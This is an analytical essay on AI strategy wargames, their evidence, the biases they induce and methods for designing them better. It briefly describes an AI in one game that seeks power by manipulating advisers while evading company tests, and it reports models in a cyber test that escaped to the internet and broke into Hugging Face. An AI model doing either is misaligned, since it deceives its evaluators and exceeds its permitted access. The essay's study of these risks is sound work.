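In the AI Futures Project's exercise, unlike RAND's, one player acts as the AI systems and draws their goals at random. These may be the goals the developers intended, different ones, or a mixture. Other people play governments, AI companies and groups such as AI safety advocates. A game can last six hours or more.

One player has described two of these games. In the first, the American government was more competent and more worried about AI than the organisers expect it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and the AI systems won easily.

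The player said China had little to bargain with. The United States had more computing power and more influence abroad, so it did not need a deal. Brazil would not support China's counterproposal because it was afraid of opposing Washington. The game also began only about nine months before superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), which left China little time. Another participant thought China could have pushed much harder for an early deal. With only one game of each kind, nobody can tell whether China's weak position or its cautious play made the difference.

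These games are good at generating possibilities to consider. In the second game, the AI wanted power but had some ethical limits and avoided flagrant misbehaviour. AI companies tested only for flagrant misbehaviour, so they found nothing wrong. The AI gained influence by advising important people and exploiting their conflicts. The player was not sure that real AI systems would be so persuasive. However persuasive they turn out to be, it is reasonable to ask whether a company's tests would catch an AI that seeks power without flagrant misbehaviour.

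At another point in the game, missiles destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which produced most new chips, more important. For example, if the world's chips amount to 24 months of production, one month's output is about 4 percent of the total. If missiles destroy three quarters of those chips, a month's output is about 17 percent of what remains. An analyst could work this out alone, but would first have to think to ask how an attack on data centres changes the value of a chip factory.

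Players have also complained about the adjudication. One who had tried both this exercise and a similar 90-minute game thought the short game had taught about as much. In both, the player wanted to trust that the simulated world would respond accurately to a creative plan, but the outcome depended on rushed rulings by the game master. The problem is worst for innovation games, because the game master is least prepared for a plan nobody has thought of before.

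Other groups have adapted the exercise. Nineteen leaders of the animal welfare movement played a version in Warsaw in September 2025, using a scenario that began in January 2029. In the game, China was using AI to run cheap, large-scale chicken farms at home and in parts of Africa. The advocates campaigned against the farms there, but price and availability mattered more to consumers. As the United States and China moved towards war, governments cared much more about food supplies than about animals.

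An earlier version of the animal game had also ended with the two countries close to war. Both versions were adapted from a game about an AI race between those countries, so the ending may reflect the source of the rules more than the likely future. The admission that the animal organisations had no strategy for such a world is harder to dismiss, because they lacked one before the game began. One participant thought that nobody playing those organisations had properly prepared a strategy.

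### Evidence that games change minds or decisions

The facilitators of Intelligence Rising believe the game can greatly change players' views. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that it made transformative AI seem possible to people who might have found the subject too speculative to discuss at work. Players also became less confident that one organisation could carry out its strategy while others pursued their own, and more aware of the importance of cybersecurity and computing power. They tended to worry about privacy and biased algorithms early in a game, and more about catastrophes later.

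These are impressions from during and just after the games, as the facilitators acknowledge. Players would naturally talk more about catastrophe as the technology tree led them to more dangerous systems, and they might return to their old opinions by the following week. In 2024, Gruetzemacher and colleagues mentioned a separate, forthcoming evaluation by Lara Mani and others that would use surveys and interviews to measure the game's influence more rigorously. The most convincing evaluation would compare players' views before the game and several months later with those of people who had only read about the same events.

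Even a lasting change of opinion would not show that the players had learned something true, which was Parson's worry about teaching games. If AI progressed unrealistically fast in the game, a player who left convinced that AGI was close would be more wrong than before.

Changed decisions would be better evidence of a game's usefulness, but they are harder to document. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what players came to believe, and Smith and colleagues describe what players wanted their government to build. Neither group traces a new law, budget or company policy to a game. To show that the Robot Insurgency scenario changed a decision, RAND would have to find, for example, an agency that wrote a plan for shutting down compromised robots after its officials had played, and have some reason to think the agency would not have written the plan anyway. That is hard because many of the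 ideas that come up in games are already in circulation, as the bill that CSIS supported shows.

### Assumptions that events have tested

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider the possibility of faster progress than they expected. The designers did not expect this timetable to be accurate, but by 2024 they thought it had been closer to reality than their estimates. They also thought the game's technology tree had been a surprisingly reasonable model of progress until then.

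This result is a problem for anyone who wants to base a game model on the best available forecasts. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which experts and professional forecasters predicted AI progress. Every forecast about capabilities and computing that can now be checked was too low, so a designer who had followed expert opinion would have made a slower and less accurate game. But the designers of Intelligence Rising chose their pace partly because the politics of a distant future is hard to role-play, so the accuracy of that pace was mostly luck. They also give no measurement of how close it came to actual progress.

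The designers were less lucky in their choice of actors. Large technology companies had their own teams, while start-ups appeared only as occasional outside shocks. By 2024, the designers acknowledged that start-ups were leading development of the most innovative AI and producing the best products. They had included Microsoft mainly because it had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and had assumed that the partnership would last. Players could not explore what happens when a small company depends on a larger one for money and computing power but also competes with it, a relationship that turned out to be one of the most important in the industry.

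The designers could correct some of their assumptions as they went along. In 2019, they noticed that talented researchers were gathering at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and made competition for talent central to the game. Computing power later became a dominant source of advantage, and they added a rule for it after a participant asked for one.

The games may also have underestimated the public. AI decided an American presidential election in only a few games, and only near the end, because the technology advanced faster than voters reacted. Wilkins cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll from September 2026 in which 63 percent of American adults supported an immediate pause in AI development. The poll suggests that the public can become alarmed well before radically transformative AI arrives. It does not prove the games wrong, because people who tell a pollster they want a pause may still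 vote on the price of food.

RAND's Robot Insurgency scenario is set in late 2025 and early 2026, less than a year after the first group played it. Nothing on the scale of the crisis it describes happened in those months. RAND also tells players to assume that technology will not have changed much by the time of the crisis, apart from what the scenario specifies. But the length of the programming tasks that leading models could complete in METR's tests roughly quadrupled in the six months to February 2026.

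A much smaller version of the scenario did occur. As CSIS notes, OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that models in a cyber test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. RAND was right that AI agents might attack outside computers without anyone ordering them to. But the agents in the scenario had no known motive, whereas OpenAI's models were trying to complete their test. The government in the scenario also took about a week to learn what had attacked it, while OpenAI itself disclosed what its models had done.

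In a case like that, the government most urgently needs a quick way to work with the AI company, something RAND's players also asked for. Tracing the attack would matter more if criminals had downloaded a model and run it on their own computers, as in the second turn of the European exercise, because its developer might have no record of what the model had done.

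## How an AI strategy game can mislead

An AI strategy game can be worse than no game, because people may leave it more confident in beliefs that it gave them no good reason to hold. This is a stronger objection than saying that games about speculative scenarios waste time. For example, a minister could join a game just to look for gaps in her plans and still leave thinking that a war over AI is more likely than she had thought before.

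Much of this danger comes from the people involved, so a better scenario would not remove it. CNA's *Wargame Pathologies* (2019), a catalogue of the ways professional wargames fail, divides a game into ten elements, including the participants, the audience and the surrounding culture as well as the scenario and the models.

### Imagining an outcome makes it seem likelier

*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) describes two experiments. In the first, run before the 1976 US presidential election with 97 students, some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others imagined Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than the others did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation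 to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's wins and losses did not differ from the other group's.

Some of the students also had to explain how the imagined event came about, but this made no further difference to how likely they thought it was. Carroll concluded that people judge an event more likely when they can picture it easily, whether or not they have a reason to expect it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic.

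Imagining an event can change what people do as well as what they believe. In experiments by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982), people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. The same researchers asked some homeowners to imagine enjoying cable television and gave others only information about it. When a cable company later offered the service, about 47 percent of the first group subscribed, compared with about 20 percent of the second.

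The effect can also reverse when an event is hard to picture. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) found that students who tried to imagine a disease with vague symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to catch it. In an AI game, robots attacking a city are easier to picture than a slow loss of skill among civil servants who rely on AI, so players might leave fearing the first too much and the second too little.

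Detail adds to the problem because people often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which can never be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) named this mistake the conjunction fallacy. They tested for it in 1982 on 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professionals. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that this suspension would then follow. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for both events.

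A finished game is a long chain of events. If a run has eight major developments and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole story has a 17 percent chance of coming true. The players may well think it much more likely, because they saw each step lead naturally to the next.

*Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes the most relevant experiment. Tetlock had spent years scoring political experts' forecasts, and he used those experts to test a claim consultants often make to clients, that imagining a wider range of futures cures overconfidence. As Econlib (2006) recounts, the experts explored many ways in which Canada might break up or the Japanese economy might develop. The probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 percent before the exercise, but afterwards the average expert's probabilities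 for Canada added up to 158 percent.

If an expert's probabilities added up to about 160 percent, a 40 percent chance for one outcome would have to fall to about 25 percent for the total to be 100. The scenario exercise also made the forecasts less accurate, because the experts raised their probabilities for things that did not happen. Open-minded experts on the country in question were affected most. Experts who saw the world through one big theory did better, since they dismissed the odd scenarios. This should worry organisers of AI games, who generally want open-minded specialists as players.

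None of these experiments tested a wargame. Tetlock's experts explored many branches, while players experience only one, so a game might mostly make whatever happened in that run seem more likely. A push towards dramatic outcomes also doesn't always make people less accurate. It did when experts considered Canada's breakup, because Canada stayed together, but forecasters in 2022 underestimated AI progress. A game with progress they considered unrealistically fast would have improved their forecasts. Its designers couldn't have known that then, however, and the same push could make players too confident that war will happen.

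Organisers could at least measure how much a game changes players' estimates. Before the first turn, each player would divide 100 points, according to likelihood, among a few outcomes that cover every possibility, such as no AGI by 2040, AGI without a disaster, and AGI with one. They would do this again after the debrief and a few months later. The fixed total prevents a player's probabilities from adding up to 158 percent, although players can still shift points to the most vivid outcome. Some changes may also be reasonable, since players sometimes hear a good argument.

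Games of Intelligence Rising often end with a dice roll that decides whether an advanced AI system is safe, and the result provides no information about real AI. If players whose roll failed leave with a higher estimate of disaster than players whose roll succeeded, the difference shows how much the ending alone affected them. Measuring this would take a page of questions per player and a few dozen games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had enough games to make this comparison, but they don't report it.

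There is some evidence that a warning helps. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (2014), Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to one of two kinds of training or to none. One group spent about 45 minutes learning to imagine more futures while avoiding mistakes such as giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. The other trained group learned to reason about probability, for instance by checking how often similar events had happened.

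Mellers and colleagues scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2. Always answering 50 percent to yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. Among people working alone, the average score in the first week of a question was 0.44 with no training, 0.41 with scenario training, and 0.40 with probability training. Over the whole year, scenario training was better than none, and probability training was better still.

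So people can imagine many futures without ruining their forecasts. But the training covered several skills at once, so nobody can say how much the warning about totals contributed. The questions stayed open for only about three months on average, so forecasters soon learned how they had done, whereas a player who predicts AGI by 2040 could wait years to find out. A short lesson in probability before an AI game would be worthwhile, mostly because it takes so little time.

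### Designers who learn from their own assumptions

The people who run a game see far more sessions of it than any player does. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that facilitating Intelligence Rising made them much more concerned about an AI race, particularly direct military conflict over AI. They had watched the side that was behind in the game attack the leader, and thought a real government might feel justified in doing the same, because without a treaty guaranteeing its independence, it could see a rival's advanced AI as a threat to its existence.

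That argument is plausible, and somebody could have made it without a game. The facilitators saw what people did under a particular set of rules, many of which encouraged conflict. Military and cyber power counted towards victory. In an earlier version, Avin and colleagues had made AI talent scarce partly to create tension between the teams. The time limit probably mattered too, since a player who attacks near the end of a session never has to govern their country after the retaliation.

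The value of this evidence depends on how often players would race or attack when real companies and governments would not. Suppose players race in 95 percent of games if real companies would race, and in 90 percent if they would not. Someone who puts the chance of a real race at 50 percent should raise it only to 51 percent after watching players race in one game. Another 42 games would add less than they seem to, because all the games had the same rules and the same three facilitators.

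Some passages in the paper come close to treating a rule of the game as a finding. The facilitators observe that in nearly all their games humanity's survival came down to a roll of the dice, which they say everyone should find unacceptable. But the designers included that roll to represent how hard it is to make advanced AI safe and to govern it. They compare it with Cold War incidents in which one officer's decision may have prevented a nuclear war. Those incidents are better evidence for the role of luck than the dice rolls are.

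The findings about American politics have a similar weakness. In the games, a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged trust between countries and tended to lead to a bad ending. But the facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other. The damage may partly reflect how players thought a Republican would behave. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, published in March 2025, Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the designers, said that a race was very sensitive to changes of power in Washington, and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now".

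Many players resisted the game's premise that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators allow that the players may have had a realistic view of markets, but they discuss the objection in a passage on common misconceptions and suggest that the players might have had trouble imagining something so extreme. They mention the East India Company as a precedent. If designers treat agreement as insight and disagreement as a failure of imagination, they cannot learn from their games that they are wrong.

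The games clearly surprised their facilitators. They describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, yet they became more willing to accept a Chinese victory in an AI race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states. Players had usually portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one, but these portrayals show how mostly Western players imagine China.

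People who only read about a game are even less able to separate its assumptions from its results. Axios reported that the project "validates growing alarm" about runaway competition and the reckless adoption of unsafe technology. A game can validate a fear only if it could come out differently were the fear mistaken. The designers had intended from the start to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and their rules made a race likely.

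The usual reply is that designers can state their assumptions in the debrief. This lets players discount a result they know came from a rule. It helps less with assumptions the designers haven't noticed, and it doesn't help people who read about the game in the news. Designers who publish results should list next to each one the rules that pushed players towards it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues partly do this by including a column for the relevant rules in their table of recurring patterns.

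Designers could also write down what they expect to happen, and why, before the first run. A better check is to play a few test games in which the companies choose their research projects at random. If their inventions still cause problems faster than the governments can deal with them, the designers should not present slow government as something they learned from the players.

Independent designers would do more to fix the problem than any disclosure. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other teams to build and run games so that people can compare the lessons. They point out that the three of them are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and that they regularly discussed their games among themselves. A second team would need different beliefs as well as different members, because a team that had read the same forecasts and shared the same fears could easily write different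 rules with the same bias.

### Who plays and who pays

The designers of Intelligence Rising found most of their groups by word of mouth, often among people already interested in AI risk. All five of their conference games were at meetings of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good and often worry about AI. The table shows how much experience the players had across all 43 games.

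| Players' connection to AI development or governance | Games |
|---|---|
| More than half worked in it | At least 10 |
| More than half were training to join it | 15 more |
| At least a couple worked in it or were training to | 14 more |
| The remaining games | At most 4 |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this expertise made the games more realistic, and to some extent it must have. Someone who has worked at an AI company will usually play its chief executive better than a random voter would. But few people train for a career in AI governance if they don't expect AI to matter much. Organisers who select for knowledge therefore also select for the belief that the subject is urgent, and players who share that belief may not question a scenario in which AGI arrives within ten years.

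The selection of players can also make a result more convincing. Many of the players knew about the dangers of advanced AI, yet no team delayed its deployment over safety concerns when the facilitator offered the chance. Such players would be expected to choose delay more often than most people, so the make-up of the groups does not explain the result. The result is still limited because a player's gamble in a game puts no lives at risk.

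Money seems to have had little influence on these facilitators. They ran about half the games unpaid and received a fixed rate for the rest, whatever happened in the game. Still, the Long Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, paid for the early research, and the game now belongs to a charity whose aims include raising awareness of AI risks. An uneventful game in which AI progress stalls would not serve that aim well, even if it were realistic.

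In military gaming, the pressure tends to be more direct. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, warns game directors about interference from their own bosses, senior players and sponsors. He once watched a retired three-star officer redesign a game during play, which badly damaged the results for the four-star officer who had commissioned it. In another game, a senior leader and the sponsor's representative overruled the director and changed the design halfway through, so the analysts could no longer compare play before and after the change.

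Some sponsors already have an answer they want the game to support. Downes-Martin borrows a list of three conditions found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud: the culprits thought they knew the answer, they were under career pressure, and nobody expected their experiments to be exactly repeatable. He thinks directors should assume that all three may apply to the people behind any important national security game.

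An AI strategy game could easily meet these conditions without anyone being dishonest. Suppose an AI company pays for a game about regulation and has its head of policy lead the team playing the government. She may sincerely think a licensing law would fail, and suggest halfway through that the facilitator make licences slower to issue. The law then fails in the game, and the company can show legislators the result.

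Most of Downes-Martin's remedies aim to keep the game director independent. The sponsor should not control the director's funding, and the director should have no career stake in the outcome. Before designing anything, the director should interview the sponsor in person and ask what the sponsor wants, why, and why nobody has provided it yet, since the answers can reveal a hidden agenda. If someone with authority insists on changing the game during play, the game's report should name that person and describe the likely effects of the change.

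These rules would limit much of the harm from interference, because they either prevent it or leave a record of it. They would not help if everyone involved sincerely shared the same view, so organisers also need people who disagree. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) proposes that rival schools of thought work together to agree on bets about the issues that divide them, with their reputations at stake. In an AI game, someone who expects AGI by 2030 and someone who expects it after 2060 could each write down which events over the next two years would count against their forecast.

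Sceptics are hard to recruit, since few people want to spend five hours on a future they consider absurd. Those who come have to play by rules that assume the future they doubt, so one sceptic among twelve players may change very little. Letting sceptics write some of the rules or share the adjudication would be more useful. They may be wrong, as people who expected slow AI progress in 2022 were, but they have a reason to look for the assumptions that everyone else has accepted.

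### Whether a game about a race encourages one

Officials who repeatedly play two governments racing to build AGI may come to see their real situation as a race. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) considers the risks of describing AI as a race as well as those of an actual race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The designers of Intelligence Rising knew of this worry and cite the paper, but their game still has two rival states and their companies pursuing the same technology.

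Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, explain how believing in an AI race could create one. One government invests more in AI because it fears falling behind. Another sees that investment as a threat and increases its own, which the first takes as proof that it was right. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an essay collection from the Bennett School of Public Policy, contains a similar warning. In it, the war historian Lawrence Freedman adds that domestic pressure can lock states into such a competition as much as any real need can.

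A game can exaggerate the rewards of racing if it ends when somebody reaches the top of a technology tree. Arbel and Tokson argue that real AI development has no finish line because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, released in September 2024, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. If the game continued for a year after the first AGI, players might find that a lead was worth less than they thought. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could give one country a more lasting lead, though they doubt it would. That possibility deserves more weight than they gave it, because they wrote six months before METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

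Designers reply that their games discourage racing, because players see how badly it ends. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wanted to show the game to members of the Trump administration to persuade them that some coordination on AI was necessary. But a player whose team agreed to slow down and then lost to a team that cheated may draw the opposite lesson and decide never to trust a treaty. Even Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who strongly favour cooperation in their recommendations, ask decision-makers to consider Vladimir Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world.

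The evidence that games have made an AI race more likely is very weak. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI "Winning the Race", and politicians of both parties have used the same language, but there is no sign that any of them got it from a game. A few hours of role-play would probably make little difference to an official who already sees AI as a race. The risk is greater for a government that has not yet decided how to see its rivals. Organisers could test for this effect by asking officials, before the game and some months later, whether they would rather speed up or negotiate.

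## Whether playing many scenarios solves the problem

The LessWrong commenter who doubted that AI wargames would be useful suggested, as a remedy, running a large number of scenarios under different assumptions. Organisers can repeat a scenario with the same rules and new players, or they can change the rules or the starting situation. Repetition shows how much of a result came from the dice and from who happened to be playing. To find out how much came from the designers' assumptions, organisers have to change those assumptions.

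The best-documented AI games have mostly been repetitions of the same game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues made no significant changes to the core rules of Intelligence Rising during the 43 games they studied. They added a set of policy rules in 2023 but left the games that used it out of the study. This makes the 43 games easier to compare, but they don't show how different rules would have changed the results. At RAND, Smith and colleagues made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs, but they also changed the players, so either change could have caused a difference between two runs.

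### More runs of the same game

Suppose that 30 of 43 games (an invented figure) end in a war. That is 70 percent, but another 43 groups of players might have gone to war more or less often. The simplest way to estimate this uncertainty is to take the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 43, which is 0.07, and go about twice that far on either side of 70 percent. This gives a 95 percent range of roughly 56 to 83 percent. If the organisers played ten times as many games and the share of wars stayed the same, the range would be about a third as wide, from 65 to 74 percent.

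That range shows how often war would break out if similar people kept playing by the same rules, not how likely war is in the world. Suppose the rules make it too easy for the side that is behind to attack, and that with realistic rules only 40 percent of games would end in war. Running more games with the flawed rules would make the organisers more confident in 70 percent without bringing them any closer to 40 percent.

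Even for the game itself, the range of 56 to 83 percent is probably too narrow. The formula treats every game as independent, but the three facilitators of Intelligence Rising passed on what they learned to each other. If one facilitator tends to let attacks succeed, we learn less from his 15 or 20 games than from the same number run by different facilitators.

Repeating a game is still worth some effort, because one run reveals very little. If the first run ends in war, war might happen in nearly every run or in only one out of five. A dozen runs would usually be enough to tell which. After that, organisers would learn more by changing something about the game than by repeating it.

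### The price of varying everything

The table shows six assumptions that the designer of an AI game might want to vary, with three settings for each. The settings are invented, except the research speeds, which roughly follow the range METR gave for Anthropic.

| Assumption | First setting | Second setting | Third setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research compared with the past | 1.3 times | 2 times | 3 times |
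| Chance that spies succeed in stealing an AI system | 1 in 6 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 2 |
| How often advanced AI disobeys its operators | Almost never | Sometimes | Often |
| Number of leading AI companies | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Chance that inspectors catch a country breaking a treaty | 10 percent | 50 percent | 90 percent |
| How long the first country to reach AGI stays ahead | Months | Years | Permanently |

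Six assumptions with three settings each produce 729 combinations. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising ran about 11 games a year, so they would need around 65 years to play each combination once. Girven reported that RAND ran its shorter exercises 52 times in about a year, and at that pace all 729 would take 14 years. Even then, the organisers couldn't separate the effect of a combination from luck, because they would have run each one only once.

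Engineers who test products have the same problem and often use an orthogonal array, a carefully chosen subset of the combinations. For six factors with three settings each, an array of 18 runs is enough to cover every pair of settings. Any two factors have nine possible pairs of settings, and each pair appears in exactly two runs. For example, two of the games would combine the fastest research with the easiest theft, and two would combine the fastest research with the weakest inspectors. At 11 games a year, the whole set would take about 20 months.

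Any three factors have 27 combinations of settings, and the array's 18 games can include at most 18 of them, so at least nine never occur. Suppose players go to war only when research is fast, inspectors are weak and the first country to reach AGI stays ahead permanently. The organisers might never play that combination, and would then conclude that war is unlikely whatever the assumptions. An array of 81 games could cover every combination of three settings, but it would take more than seven years.

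Luck is a bigger problem for games than for most engineering tests. In the 18-run array, each setting of a factor appears in only six games. Suppose war breaks out in four of the six games with the fastest research and in two of the six with the slowest. This would be weak evidence that fast research causes wars, because if the speed of research made no difference and half of all games ended in war, a gap at least that large would still appear 39 percent of the time.

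The 18 games also cannot fully separate the effect of one factor from the combined effect of two others. If easy theft and weak inspectors cause trouble only when they occur together, some of that trouble may look like an effect of the number of companies. An engineer can often rule this out because she knows how the parts of a machine affect each other, but people run AI games partly to learn how the factors interact.

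An array is therefore useful for finding surprises but poor at measuring anything. If two games with easy theft and weak inspectors both go badly in the same unexpected way, the organisers could study that combination by playing it another ten times.

### Games with a control group

Organisers who care mainly about one assumption can run an experiment like the one proposed for hypersonic weapons. Andrew Reddie and his colleagues argued for this approach in *Next-generation wargames* (*Science*, 2018). They wanted to combine wargames with the experimental methods of social science and use online games to collect far more data than a roomful of officials could provide.

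They built SIGNAL, the game with the unlabelled map, for this purpose. *Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) used 425 online games to test whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. Each game had three players and lasted up to five rounds. In the 209 control games, two of the countries had only large nuclear weapons. In the 216 treatment games, they also had small, precise ones and others designed to disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

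Reddie and Goldblum's statistical results imply that somebody used a nuclear weapon in about 73 percent of the games, with or without the extra weapons. The odds were 2 percent higher with them, but the uncertainty range runs from about a third lower to more than half higher. Even 425 games, which Reddie and Goldblum believed to be the largest wargaming dataset anyone had collected, were too few to rule out a fairly large effect in either direction.

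They also checked whether players exploited the final round. Everyone knew it was the last, so a player could launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation. When the researchers left out that round, the extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24 percent, but the increase was still not statistically significant. Letting players know which round was last, a detail unrelated to the research question, may therefore have hidden part of the weapons' effect.

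In a survey about similar crises, by contrast, people who read about the crises and recommended a response were significantly more likely to choose nuclear weapons if low-yield ones were available. Goldblum and Reddie later wrote for a general audience that they had found some support for the theory that low-yield weapons make nuclear use more likely. That support came mostly from the survey. When a survey and a game produce different results on the same question, a control group alone cannot show which is closer to how leaders would behave.

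No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a game in which players use one 73 percent of the time looks absurd as a forecast. *Experimental Wargames to Address the Complexity—Scarcity Gap* (Lakkaraju, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2020) says such a game is meant to detect a change in behaviour when conditions change, and that this comparison can be valid within the game even if players don't behave as they would in real life. Players in both groups might be far too willing to use nuclear weapons, and the game could still correctly show that a new weapon makes them more willing.

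This is a good reply to someone who complains that AI games exaggerate the chance of war. If the same exaggeration affects both groups, much of it may cancel out when researchers compare them. But the size of an effect can also depend on the rest of the game model. An inspection treaty might prevent many wars in a game where inspectors nearly always catch cheats and none in a game where they rarely do. An experiment in the first game could measure the treaty's effect there precisely, but researchers would still need to know how good real inspectors are to apply the result to the real world.

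Experiments also need many more games than organisers of AI wargames usually run. Suppose 70 percent of games without a treaty end in war, and a treaty cuts this to 50 percent, which would be a large effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 90 games with the treaty and 90 without. Running that many would take 16 years at the pace of Intelligence Rising. With only six games of each kind, even five wars without the treaty and one with it would not quite meet the standard.

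SIGNAL's designers could collect hundreds of games because the rules settle every move without an umpire and people could join through a web browser, including from Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They also gave players a fixed set of cards. An AI strategy game could work this way if it tested a narrow question, such as whether companies share more safety research when they can see each other's progress. But players with a fixed set of cards cannot invent a new kind of treaty, and that kind of invention is a large part of what people want from these games. Unless computers take over some of the work, organisers will have to choose between many simple games and a few open ones.

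### Looking for policies that hold up

Analysts who build computer models for governments faced a similar problem decades ago. In *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, Bankes (1992) imagines the Joint Chiefs of Staff commissioning a combat simulation to help them decide which weapons to buy. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs. Analysts have time to run only a few cases, and there are too many inputs to check how much the results depend on them. The project eventually fails because of its size, and work starts at once on a replacement.

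Bankes, who worked at RAND, thought the basic mistake was to use a model to make predictions when nobody could check it by experiment. Adding detail to such a model makes it look more realistic without making it more accurate. AI games could easily have the same problem if designers respond to every complaint about realism by adding another rule.

Bankes proposed a different use for models, called exploratory modelling, which he developed further in *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993). An analyst builds several models that are consistent with what people know, and treats each run as an experiment on the model instead of a forecast. She then looks for conclusions that are true in every plausible model. The product is an argument that people can check for themselves. He compared the computer to a blackboard, which helps people work something out but gives them no reason to believe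 the result.

He left games out of his discussion, but most of his reasoning applies to them. Since nobody can run every plausible model, he recommended choosing the cases that would do most to settle an argument. For example, supporters of an AI treaty could play it only under the assumptions worst for it, with easy theft, weak inspectors and a permanent advantage for whoever reaches AGI first. If the treaty held in a dozen such games, they could reasonably argue that it would hold under easier conditions, without playing the other 728 combinations. The CSIS team did something like this when it gave China favourable assumptions in most of its 24 runs.

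This shortcut works only if the organisers know which assumptions are worst. Weak inspectors are clearly bad for a treaty. Fast AI research is harder to judge, because it gives governments less time to negotiate but might also frighten them into keeping their promises, so the organisers would have to play the scenario with both fast and slow research.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned these ideas into a method called robust decision making. They designed it for "deep uncertainty," when people do not know or cannot agree on how causes lead to effects, how likely different outcomes are, or how good each outcome would be. AI strategy has all three problems.

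An analyst lists the policies under consideration and the uncertain facts. A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and scores every policy in each one. The analyst picks a policy that does reasonably well nearly everywhere, and the computer searches for scenarios in which it fails. People use those failures to improve the policy, and the search starts again. They are looking for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well across all the scenarios even if it is best in none.

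Lempert and colleagues illustrate the need for many scenarios with predictions from 1893, when the American Press Association asked 74 commentators to describe life in the 1990s. One expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission. Another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Some predictions were good, but nobody in 1893 could have known which, so a planner would have done better to prepare for a wide range of them than to rely on one.

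A computer can produce a million scenarios only if somebody has written down how everything in them works. That is feasible for the cost of computer chips or the odds of an accident, but much harder for a rival government's reaction to a broken promise, which is where human players are most useful. An organiser could let a computer run the parts of an AI game that depend on dice and tables, use it to find the few combinations in which the choice of policy matters most, and have people play only those.

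### A worked example of regret

Lempert and colleagues compare policies by their regret, an idea they take from the statistician Leonard Savage. A policy's regret in a scenario is the best score that any of the policies achieves there, minus its own score. If the best policy scores 80 and the one a government chose scores 60, the regret is 20. Savage's rule, known as minimax regret, is to choose the policy whose largest regret across the scenarios is smallest.

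Suppose a government is considering three policies. Policy A is to concentrate on defence, by protecting its AI companies from spies and its power grid from attack. Policy B is to race ahead. Policy C is to sign a treaty under which inspectors count each country's AI chips. The table gives each policy an invented score out of 100 in each of four scenarios, with the regret in brackets.

| Scenario | A: defend | B: race | C: treaty |
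|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals are far behind | 60 (20) | 80 (0) | 70 (10) |
| Secrets leak, so no lead lasts | 50 (0) | 30 (20) | 45 (5) |
| AI brings great wealth and few accidents | 30 (60) | 90 (0) | 75 (15) |
| Advanced AI is hard to control | 40 (0) | 10 (30) | 35 (5) |
| Largest regret | 60 | 30 | 15 |

The treaty ranks first although it is not the best policy in any scenario. A government that chose it would never be more than 15 points worse off than if it had known the future. The treaty also has the highest average and worst-case scores, so it looks very safe.

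Now suppose everyone has overlooked a fifth scenario. Researchers discover how to train advanced AI with so few chips that a country can hide them in an ordinary office building. The inspectors find nothing, and the government that trusted them falls far behind. In this scenario, defence scores 50, racing scores 60 and the treaty scores 5, so the treaty's regret is 55. The largest regrets are now 60 for defence, 30 for racing and 55 for the treaty, so the government should race.

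The first four scenarios haven't changed. The treaty seemed robust only because nobody had thought of the situation in which it would fail. Every policy chosen this way has the same weakness, however many scenarios the computer generates. An exercise with a million scenarios would also have favored the treaty if they all assumed that AI needs a lot of chips.

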